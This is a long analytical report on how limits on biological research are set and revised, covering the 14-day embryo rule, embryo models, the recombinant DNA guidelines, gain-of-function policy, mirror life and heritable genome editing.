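The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved first. In 2021 it removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities, as Origo's *Brit tudósok lazítani akarnak az embrió kíséltetekre vonatkozó törvényen* (2023) reports. It set no new limit. It asked scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussion, and said that a specialised committee could consider individual projects where the public and the law supported longer culture. The society cannot change any country's law, so its guidelines matter most in places such as the United States, where no federal statute sets a limit for privately funded laboratories.

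In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended extending the limit to 28 days. The British regulator, the HFEA, followed a year later. Its scientific advisers discussed the rule on 7 October 2024, and its board took up the question on 20 November (HFEA, *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024*, 2024). In its public statement, the HFEA calls for a longer limit without specifying the length. The figure of 28 days appears in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, published by the charity PET, and Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, announced the recommendation at PET's conference. An international group of experts has since proposed a "roadmap" to 28 days, according to BioNews.

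Legislatures have been much slower. By early December 2026 neither Britain nor the Netherlands had lengthened the 14-day limit, although Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, had moved a House of Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June.

In 2026 the Dutch parliament approved a bill that would allow scientists to create embryos for research, while keeping the 14-day limit. Dutch scientists had been restricted to embryos left over from IVF, which are too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. The lower house passed the bill by 90 votes to 59 in December 2025, and the Senate by 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos exclusivamente para* (2026) reports that scientists may keep these embryos for at most 14 days and may not place them in a womb. A central committee must also approve each project as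 justified and proportionate. On 1 December the bill was still awaiting royal assent.

*The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze, reports that the Dutch Christian Union party urged parliament not to "cross this line" and predicted that cloning and heritable genetic modification would follow. The bill keeps both illegal, so the prediction is about what later parliaments would allow. Supporters might point out that Britain has allowed scientists to create embryos for research for decades without either of these following. British scientists rarely do so because they must show that leftover embryos would not work for their study. The Nuffield Council's reviewers found three British studies that had used specially created embryos and 121 that had used donated ones.

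France's 2021 bioethics law includes a 14-day limit and requires parliament to re-examine the whole law within seven years. The British Act has no such review clause. In *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, Willows (2026) asks what the next revision might mean for embryos and embryo models.

### The case for 28 days and the case for 14

Researchers most want to see gastrulation, which begins around day 14 and takes about a week, so the present limit stops them just as the process starts. Many congenital disorders originate in that week, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, which gives the heart as an example. The heart forms through many precisely timed interactions between groups of cells, any of which can go wrong. Some scientists call the period from the second week to the fifth the "black box" of human development. They hope that studying this period would help explain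 miscarriage and spina bifida and make IVF more successful.

This would justify a limit of about 21 days, which John Harris, a British bioethicist, proposed in 2016. The argument for a fourth week rests partly on another visible marker, the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, by about day 28. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a digest of an article on how to make the change, quotes the article's claim that this gives a clear cut-off, before neurons and sensations arise. Supporters also say that a longer limit would let scientists learn more from each donated embryo. Donations to British research fell from about 17,000 embryos in 2004 to 675 in 2019.

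The regulators' other argument is about national standing. The HFEA says a longer limit would help keep the UK a place where science can flourish, and Danielle Hamm of the Nuffield Council has warned of the country "falling behind". That may be true, but the same argument would support almost any relaxation, including an extension to 60 days.

Thompson said the HFEA's board had heard from some opponents of an extension who reject all embryo research, and from others who accept the present rule but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before anyone extends it. Those who want to wait have a reasonable point, since only a small number of studies have reached even day 12. An embryo in a dish at day 20 might differ so much from one in the womb that it would reveal little about miscarriage. Scientists cannot find out whether human embryos differ this much without growing some that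 long, but they could learn a good deal from monkey embryos first.

Researchers can also use substitutes, including tissue from miscarriages and terminations, collections of preserved embryos from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, animals, and models grown from stem cells. Ilse Bezaan, a senator from the Dutch Party for Freedom who voted against the 2026 bill, said that "good alternatives" made it unnecessary. The Nuffield Council holds that all of them have limitations and none suits every scientific question.

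*When to create embryos or organoids for research* argues that the 14-day limit fits no theory of moral status. If embryos matter because they are human or could become people, destroying one is wrong on day 2 as well as on day 15. If they matter because of what they can currently feel or do, the limit is much too strict, because a two-week embryo has no such capacities. The same reasoning counts against a 28-day limit, since a four-week embryo cannot feel anything either. People who hold the second theory should want a limit tied to sentience, which would come considerably later. But voters hold both theories, and a limit between what each group would choose may be the only one that most of them can accept. This political defence of 14 days works about as well for 28 if people can be brought to accept it.

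The 14-day limit has an advantage over a 28-day limit because many countries already use it. BBC Science Focus notes that an extension would put Britain out of step with the United States, Japan, China and much of Europe.

### Asking the public

Much of the case for any limit depends on what people will accept, so both sides have an interest in measuring public opinion. PET says the British public was open to an extension in a 2017 YouGov poll for the BBC, a 2022 Ipsos survey that PET commissioned, and a 2023 public dialogue.

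In a 2023 public dialogue, 70 people broadly reflective of the UK population spent over 15 hours in workshops with scientists, ethicists, philosophers and others, according to the Babraham Institute (2023), a biology research centre near Cambridge. Most of them supported extending or changing the 14-day rule in some way, so long as regulation stayed strict. Participants also worried that a change could lead to genetically altered people, and wanted rules for embryo models. The organisers belonged to a research programme on human development whose scientists would benefit from an extension, though this does not make the finding wrong. They recommended consulting more people, in more settings.

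The Nuffield Council on Bioethics took up that recommendation. It first held "community conversations" with 135 people, including some whom medical research usually overlooks and some with relevant personal experience. A Citizens' Summit followed in early 2026. The Council's *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes a plan for more than 100 people, chosen to reflect the population, to attend six sessions over two months, four of them online, totalling 25 hours. They would learn about embryo research and its alternatives, deliberate and then reach conclusions.

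The participants also heard fictional scenes set in possible futures. In one, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about new research into repeated miscarriage. Such scenes make an abstract rule easier to discuss, but their writers have some influence over which considerations feel vivid.

The project's oversight group includes a faith consultant, ethicists and embryo researchers, among them Marta Shahbazi, a lead author on the Cambridge study that reached day 13. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records the group's advice that the final report should include the views of people who want a lower limit and of those who want no limit. The group also asked whether there was evidence of participants changing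 their minds. The Council planned to publish the findings in autumn 2026, alongside its own ethical analysis. In early December its website carried the audio scenes but apparently no results.

### A renegotiable compromise, or never a limit

Defenders of revision usually describe the rule as a bargain in which scientists got permission to do research that many citizens disliked, and citizens got a limit that anyone could check. They say the two sides can renegotiate, provided they do it in the open. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at the University of Edinburgh, holds a demanding version of this view. According to BioEdge, she thinks the public should be free to tighten the limit as well as extend it, and that nobody should consult people merely to reassure them.

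Critics reply that a limit was never a limit if people move it as soon as it constrains anyone. The timing gives them some support. Harris called for a 21-day limit in the same week that the two groups published their results, and BioEdge quotes him claiming an "overwhelming consensus of scientific opinion, as of this week". Three supporters of the research, among them the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, wrote in a commentary on the 2016 studies that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it". If so, its 25 quiet years are poor evidence that it could restrain researchers who were able to break it.

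The ten years since then provide better evidence, and it favours the rule. Both groups stopped at day 13. British researchers are still bound by the rule, although their own regulator wants the law changed, and the Dutch parliament kept the 14-day limit while relaxing other parts of embryo law. The limit has therefore constrained, for a decade, people who want to cross it, and a later change would not alter that.

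The critics are right, more narrowly, that an embryo at day 20 is the same kind of thing it was in 1990, though scientists could now learn more from it. That is a reason to reconsider the limit only if it was always a balance between the embryo's status and the benefits of research, and the members of Parliament who voted for it probably disagreed about whether it was such a balance.

Whether a 28-day limit would hold therefore depends on the reasons given for it. The argument that researchers could learn more would apply equally on day 29. The closing of the neural tube at least provides a reason to stop, and if Parliament moves the limit, it would do well to write that reason into the Act.

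### Embryo models

Under the 14-day rule, the days are counted from fertilisation. Since the 2010s, scientists have used stem cells to grow structures that resemble embryos. These structures, called stem cell-based embryo models, are made without egg or sperm, so there is no fertilisation to count from. Some imitate a whole early embryo and others only part of one.

Counting days in the dish does not help much either. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* points out that models can skip stages, including fertilisation and implantation, and do not develop at a predictable pace. One kind, the gastruloid, resembles parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, which is past the limit, but it generally lacks the region where the brain would form and the tissues an embryo needs to implant, so as a whole it does not match an embryo of any age.

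The rule's other marker, the primitive streak, does not depend on fertilisation, but it can apply too broadly. Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist in George Church's genetics laboratory at Harvard, describes clusters of cells, originally derived from human skin, that organised themselves and showed features of a streak. She thinks they were probably not embryos. If regulators applied the streak test to every such cluster, they would stop research on things that could never develop into anything.

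Church, Lunshof and their colleagues proposed in 2017 that limits on embryo models should refer directly to the features people find morally troubling. A rule might, for example, forbid any model that could feel pain, regardless of its age or how it was made. Such a rule would be closer to what people care about than a day count, but much harder to check, because there is no agreed test for whether a cluster of cells can feel.

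Australia kept its 14-day rule and extended it to some embryo models. In June 2020 its Embryo Research Licensing Committee halted work on iBlastoids, models that Australian scientists had made from reprogrammed body cells, while it considered whether they were legally embryos. It decided that they met the legal definition of a human embryo. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* reports that the first licence, in October 2022, allowed scientists to make up to 117,010 iBlastoids and required each experiment to end before 14 days or at the first sign of a primitive streak or of gastrulation. This approach can work for a model that closely follows an embryo's normal timetable, but it would be much less useful for a gastruloid, which is past the first signs of gastrulation almost from the start.

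The Nuffield Council recommended the opposite for Britain. In PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, it asks Parliament to distinguish models from embryos in law, to ban anyone from placing a model in the body of a woman or an animal, and to prevent anyone from developing a model capable of pain or awareness. The ISSCR has also moved towards prohibitions without a day limit. Its 2021 guidelines gave closer review to models that imitated the whole embryo than to those that did not. In 2025 it dropped that distinction, asked for oversight and a defined endpoint for all three-dimensional models, and added a ban on growing any model to the point where it might survive as a living being.

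Britain has no specific law on embryo models, only a voluntary code of practice that Cambridge researchers and PET published in 2024. An Australian scientist needs a licence to make an iBlastoid and must destroy it when a primitive streak appears, while a British scientist can make one without an embryo research licence and follow the code or her own judgement on when to stop.

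## Limits on laboratory biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Unlike the 14-day rule, which protects embryos, most limits on laboratory biology protect the public from what researchers might make. Evidence is more likely to change these limits, because experiments can sometimes show whether a microbe is dangerous but cannot show how much an embryo matters.

### From a halt to guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They called the result recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some of them feared that an altered strain might escape and spread disease.

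In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, which involved genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and DNA from animal viruses. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop recombinant DNA from spreading. Nobody could enforce it, but scientists apparently observed it. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, for an advisory committee, and the government created one that October.

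About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the halt. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. These barriers could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments because no existing barrier seemed good enough.

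The NIH committee then debated three versions of detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. That autumn, Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise the meeting, wrote that the guidelines were meant to "eliminate or minimize" any hazards.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory with good safety practices (P1) to a sealed facility (P4), and three levels of biological containment. The committee assigned a combination of the two to each kind of experiment. Work with primate DNA, for example, needed stricter containment than work with DNA from cold-blooded animals, because primate DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people.

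Some experiments were off limits at any containment level. NIH-funded researchers could not copy DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, transfer genes for powerful toxins, or release an organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. The guidelines described such releases as "not to be initiated at the present time", which suggests that the committee expected to revisit the ban.

The guidelines governed only NIH-supported research, as NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* shows. Other federal agencies adopted them, and many companies submitted their work voluntarily, but bills to bind private industry failed in Congress. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was one of several cities that acted on their own. In July 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of local residents had studied the question. Early the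 next year, the board recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

### How the NIH relaxed the guidelines

The first important evidence came from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut infections reviewed what scientists knew about K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA in ordinary experiments could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The historian Susan Wright later pointed out that some participants still worried about K-12 passing its new DNA to hardier strains, a concern that Gorbach played down in his summary.

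In December 1978, thirty months after the guidelines appeared, the NIH issued the first major revision of them. It lowered containment for many experiments, exempted others, and allowed the director to make exceptions to the bans. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, also broadened the advisory committee, which until then had consisted of scientists. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that 14 new members joined on 29 December 1978, six of them non-biologists. It also reports that, for later changes, the committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the director made the final decision.

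The NIH had meanwhile tested one of the original fears. Its scientists, led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, worked in the highest containment and exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. In January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment for some, but not all, experiments with K-12. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

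By the early 1980s the NIH was revising the guidelines about every three months. In 1981 two members of the committee, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making them voluntary. A working group under Susan Gottesman, an NIH geneticist, prepared an alternative based on a new evaluation of the risks. The NIH kept the guidelines mandatory and issued a looser version in April 1982. By then the guidelines allowed environmental release, which they had previously banned, with approval from the NIH and a local biosafety committee.

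The evidence that K-12 experiments were safe was good, and nobody has traced an outbreak to the ones for which the NIH first relaxed its rules. But studies of a feeble gut bacterium reveal little about a microbe that scientists want to survive outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge blocked the test in 1984 because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and it went ahead in 1987. Scientists and the new biotechnology companies also wanted looser rules, so evidence was probably not the only reason the rules changed so quickly.

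The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards that would also remove "red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new policy would cover natural microbes that cause disease in people, along with toxins and genetically modified cells. The rules would then depend less on whether researchers have combined DNA and more on whether the result could hurt anyone. The NIH took comments until 19 October.

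### What Asilomar left out

Many critics accept that the containment rules worked but object to how little else the scientists discussed. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained in 1975 that "no explicit consideration was given to the broader social or ethical implications". Inf'OGM (2025), a French group that campaigns on genetically modified organisms, quotes him as saying that the work might be a prelude to engineering plants, animals and eventually people. Another campaign group, GMWatch (2025), cites the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses, and dealt with "the means, not the ends".

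The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that Asilomar became a model in which scientists decide which risks deserve discussion and lawmakers follow. Critics have since made the same complaint about genome editing. If the public hears only about escaping bacteria, people will ask how to contain them and may never ask whether anyone should redesign living things.

Weapons are the clearest case of a subject that mattered at the time, because the Soviet Union was already setting up a secret programme to make more dangerous pathogens through genetic engineering. A discussion at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme, since the Soviet government was breaking a treaty it had signed in 1972.

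Berg later said that the organisers deliberately left out ethics and weapons, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. Defenders can add that the participants could answer a narrow question in three days, and that wider discussion followed. In 1982 a presidential commission published a report on the ethics of genetic engineering in humans. *Splicing Life* found no fundamentally new ethical issues but called for public scrutiny of gene therapy, which the NIH committee, by then with public members, took on. This later discussion is a good defence as far as gene therapy goes, but it is a weaker answer to Hurlbut, because the technique was already in wide use when the commission met and only its applications were still open to debate.

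Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, tried to make the fiftieth anniversary meeting in February 2025 broader. They brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for four days, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The participants split into five groups, covering pathogens and weapons, AI, synthetic cells and mirror life, the use of engineered organisms outside laboratories, and the future of biotechnology in general.

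The 1975 Asilomar meeting produced a single consensus statement, while the 2025 meeting produced 27 separate "entreaties", according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). An entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers to be published (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*), so a tenth of the participants could publish one, and the meeting as a whole concluded very little. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that an open statement issued during the meeting challenged its democratic legitimacy and opposed letting scientists regulate themselves.

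### Pathogen research: a trigger that kept changing

Some virologists make pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory to learn how they might evolve, often called gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after a dispute over bird flu experiments and a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing work on a different category, pathogens likely to become both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects. Covid-19, and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, led to a third definition of the research to be reviewed in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)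 reports that the new definition covered more experiments, but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, officials adopted the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because they found "gain of function" too vague.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a new policy within 120 days. The order brought back the vague term and broadened it to cover far more, including experiments with no prospect of causing a pandemic. Experts quoted in *Science* called the wording overly broad. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the order cautious support. The new policy came more than ten months after the deadline.

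The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, and bringing back an extinct one. Research that might lead to one of them can be funded only after an independent panel has checked that it falls outside the ban. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described this as "for the first time, an explicit prohibition" in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

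The seven outcomes in the ban closely match seven kinds of experiment in a 2012 policy, which called for extra review when scientists did them with any of 15 listed agents. The government kept its description of worrying experiments, dropped the list of agents, and replaced the review with a prohibition. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces most of the outcomes back to a 2004 report. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, thinks no list could cover everything that biologists might come up with.

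The prohibition also leaves room for judgment and revision. A footnote to the definition states that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. A red line does not normally allow such weighing. If officials weigh the benefits generously, the ban becomes another case-by-case review, and if they ignore the footnote, the ban could stop useful work on almost any pathogen. Lipsitch has said that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The White House science office must also revisit the policy at least every four years.

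The 2025 suspension still governs laboratory work for now, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. It gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, a deadline that passed in mid-November, although another passage of the government's policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects fit poorly under a rule prompted mainly by fear of a pandemic.

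The ban applies only to federally funded research, so a privately funded company can legally do an experiment that a university cannot do with a federal grant. The government can cut off funding to institutions that hide banned work, and it encourages others to apply similar checks, but it concedes that stopping privately funded research of this kind would require a new law.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

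In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they warned that people, animals and plants might fail to detect one. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics would not work. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but a sufficiently robust strain might find enough. If such a strain escaped from a laboratory, they argued, nobody could deploy countermeasures widely enough to stop it from spreading and evolving in the wild.

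The scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that even a much less successful mirror bacterium could do irreversible harm. Most of them had begun as sceptics. Several had wanted to create mirror bacteria, according to JCVI, a research institute whose scientists took part. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked towards mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the idea was no longer science fiction because she could list the remaining steps. People who give up their own project because of a danger deserve a serious hearing, though they can still misjudge its size.

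The 2024 group's recommendation on mirror life puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. The group opposes creating mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), but would allow research on mirror molecules to continue. Like the 1974 halt, this is a conditional moratorium, but the condition is much harder to meet. Berg's group would have accepted better containment as a reason to resume, whereas the 2024 group rules that out and opposes creating mirror organisms even with built-in safeguards.

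One objection to the ban is that the danger is theoretical. The kz24.news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* says that British scientific advisers were unsure how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, because the reversed molecules that hide a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. Supporters of the ban can reply that the most direct test would be to make the organism, which they want to prevent. But researchers can learn a good deal without making it, for example by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Reassuring results would weaken the case for the ban.

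Another objection is that banning something so distant is premature. The group thought mirror life "at least a decade away", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that early rules often address the wrong risk. RAND, an American research organisation, might usually advise watching a technology and managing the harms as they appear, but its *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that waiting would not help here because the first viable organism could make containment impossible. RAND also expects few reliable early warnings, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Adamala's list of remaining steps gives some reason to doubt that, since governments could watch for laboratories completing them.

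The limit is also hard to draw because it depends partly on a scientist's goal. Some components would help drug makers but also bring a mirror cell closer, and a laboratory could build them for either reason. The scientists want to protect useful chemistry, so they cannot ban everything that leads towards a mirror cell. But restricting only the last steps would leave less time to react if somebody ignored the rule.

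RAND expects that some people may reject the warnings about mirror life, believe that they can control the organism, or see it as a weapon. It proposes that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint, and it advises against secrecy because the materials and skills are spread around the world. Adamala's co-signatories also worry that someone might create mirror life. An article in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint must become lasting policy, since it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology exists. Its writers had also signed an appeal against creating mirror life at the 2025 Asilomar meeting.

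Governments have started to respond, but mostly with warnings. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board said in 2026 that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread among people or through the environment, according to kz24.news, and scientists and regulators met in Singapore that September to discuss them. 虎嗅网 reported the same month that no government had yet passed a law against the research, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper dated 31 July, that governments had not yet set out policy responses. This was slightly out of date, because a six-word footnote in the American policy published three days earlier bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

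### Evidence, politics and limits set in advance

The NIH loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA because scientists could test the danger without risking a disaster. They could see what a feared organism did to mice in a sealed laboratory, then lower the containment by one level. The agency could have reversed a mistaken revision at the next quarterly meeting.

Tests have settled much less about enhanced pathogens. Making a virus more transmissible improves the chance of preparing for a natural outbreak but carries a small chance of causing one. Nobody can measure either chance well, and scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused Covid-19. Accidents, a pandemic and a change of president therefore did more than experiments to move the limit, first loosening it and then sharply tightening it. Political pressure can still lead to sensible rules, and Lipsitch had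 argued for stricter ones long before Trump adopted them. But repeated changes also burden researchers. A virologist who started a five-year federal project in 2023 will have worked under three sets of rules by the time it ends.

Supporters of a ban on mirror life have the advantage of acting before any company sells it or any patient is waiting for it, but they lack a body that could decide whether evidence of safety is compelling. In 1974 Berg's group asked for a committee along with the halt, and that committee later publicly heard the case for relaxing the rules. So far, mirror life is limited only by the judgement of individual scientists and funders and, in the United States, by a footnote that the White House could delete at its next review without new evidence of safety.

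## Heritable genome editing: how a prohibition became a list of conditions

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Like mirror life, it worried scientists long before anyone could do it. For decades scientists and governments mostly treated it as off limits. Since 2015 expert committees have instead listed conditions under which it might go ahead, and critics say the committees did so before the public had decided whether it should happen at all.

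### The barrier between body cells and heritable cells

Most cells in the body, such as skin and blood cells, are somatic, meaning that a person does not pass their DNA on to children. Eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them make up the germline. Repairing a gene in a patient's blood cells changes one person, who can usually consent, but repairing the same gene in an embryo changes the future child and perhaps that child's descendants, none of whom can consent.

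In the United States this distinction became policy in 1985. The NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA had agreed to review proposals to put DNA into patients. It felt some urgency because Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already tried it on two patients abroad in 1980. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, trace the policy's wording to a paragraph that three members of a working group drafted over lunch on 1 April 1985. One of the three, Susan Gottesman, had earlier helped to revise the laboratory guidelines. After the paragraph was edited, the committee announced that it would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations", a policy that lasted until 2019.

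The sentence made the American limit closer to a moratorium with no end date than to a red line. It bound only researchers with NIH funding, and the words "at present" allowed for a change of mind. The working group also had a tactical reason for it. In 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians had signed a letter against engineering the human germline, and the group wanted to keep that dispute away from gene therapy for sick patients.

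Europe drew a red line in Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 1997. The article prohibits changes to the human genome that aim to alter descendants. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher, reports in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019) that the treaty bound 29 countries. She also cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned heritable editing by law and four banned it in guidelines.

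In a 2020 OUPblog post, the sociologist John Evans describes a slope with the treatment of disease in living patients at the top and, at the bottom, a society that designs people for particular purposes, as in the novel *Brave New World*. He argues that people were willing to step onto the slope because they trusted the line between somatic and germline editing to stop the slide.

Evans thinks conditions cannot replace this line, because each is a "speed bump" that people can get over. If designing children became safe, a safety condition would permit it. A rule that respects parents' choices permits whatever parents choose. A limit to "health" could permit almost any improvement, because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing.

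His slippery-slope argument needs evidence that allowing one use leads to others, and mitochondrial donation provides a little. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, carry some DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Doctors can move the main DNA from a woman's egg or embryo into a donor's, so that a child avoids the mother's mitochondrial disease. The UK Parliament legalised this in 2015 for serious disease, although daughters could pass on the donor's mitochondria. By 2017 a clinic in Kyiv had used a similar technique to treat infertility. The use had widened quickly, but in a different country. Baylis notes that British law allows the technique for mitochondrial disease, so the case is better evidence that a limit in one country cannot bind clinics in another than that Britain's own limit was weakening.

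George Church, the Harvard geneticist, doubts that the line is in the right place. He argued in 2020 that treatments for body cells will become enhancements as they get cheaper, and that these could reach the billions of people already alive, whereas embryo editing could reach only newborns. Church has an interest in the field, having co-founded dozens of companies, but if he is right, a society could get near the bottom of Evans's slope without editing the germline.

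### The wording from 2015 to 2023

In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described CRISPR-Cas9, which uses a piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. Editing an embryo became a practical possibility, so experts had to take a position on it. That position changed in five steps.

| Year | Who decided | Position on use in patients | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
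| 2015 | 12-member committee of the first international summit | Irresponsible until it is safe and society broadly agrees | Two conditions, one of them outside scientists' control |
| 2017 | Committee of two US national academies | Trials possible in future, for serious conditions only | A list of criteria for going ahead |
| 2018 | 14-member committee of the second summit | Irresponsible "at this time" | No mention of societal consensus; a call for a pathway to trials |
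| 2020 | 18-member commission of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society | Not ready | A detailed pathway, starting with a few serious diseases |
| 2023 | Committee of the third summit, with members from 11 countries | Unacceptable "at this time" | Whether to use it at all becomes an open question again |

### Two conditions, then ten

Scientific groups mostly defended the old barrier on grounds of safety, as Evans notes in Medical Xpress' *Are we ready?* (2021), so their defence would weaken as the technique improved. In August 2015, for example, American and Japanese gene-therapy societies took "a strong stance" against making edited embryos that could develop, citing safety and ethical concerns.

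The organising committee of the Washington summit that December declared in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that any clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Scientists can satisfy the first condition by doing experiments, but they cannot satisfy the second, which makes it the closest thing in the statement to a replacement for the old barrier.

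The committee had ten researchers in biology and medicine, a philosopher (Baylis) and a law professor. One member, Paul Berg, had led the call for a halt to recombinant DNA work in 1974. The committee did not say how to recognise a consensus. It also wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis", but did not specify a date or what kind of evidence to consider. It did ask the academies to create an international forum to discuss possible uses.

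The two US academies that had co-hosted the summit published their own report fourteen months later. According to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), trials could go ahead for serious conditions under stringent oversight. The report proposed a regulatory framework in which Baylis counts ten points. The framework required a reliable way to prevent the technique from spreading beyond serious disease, which would have put a new barrier further down Evans's slope.

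An article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, said that the 2017 report "effectively lifted" the 2015 moratorium. This slightly overstates the change, since neither statement was legally binding and the academies did not propose starting trials immediately. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, reports a more careful description by the German Ethics Council, which saw a shift from ruling out heritable editing while its risks were unknown to calling it "permissible if risks are accurately determined".

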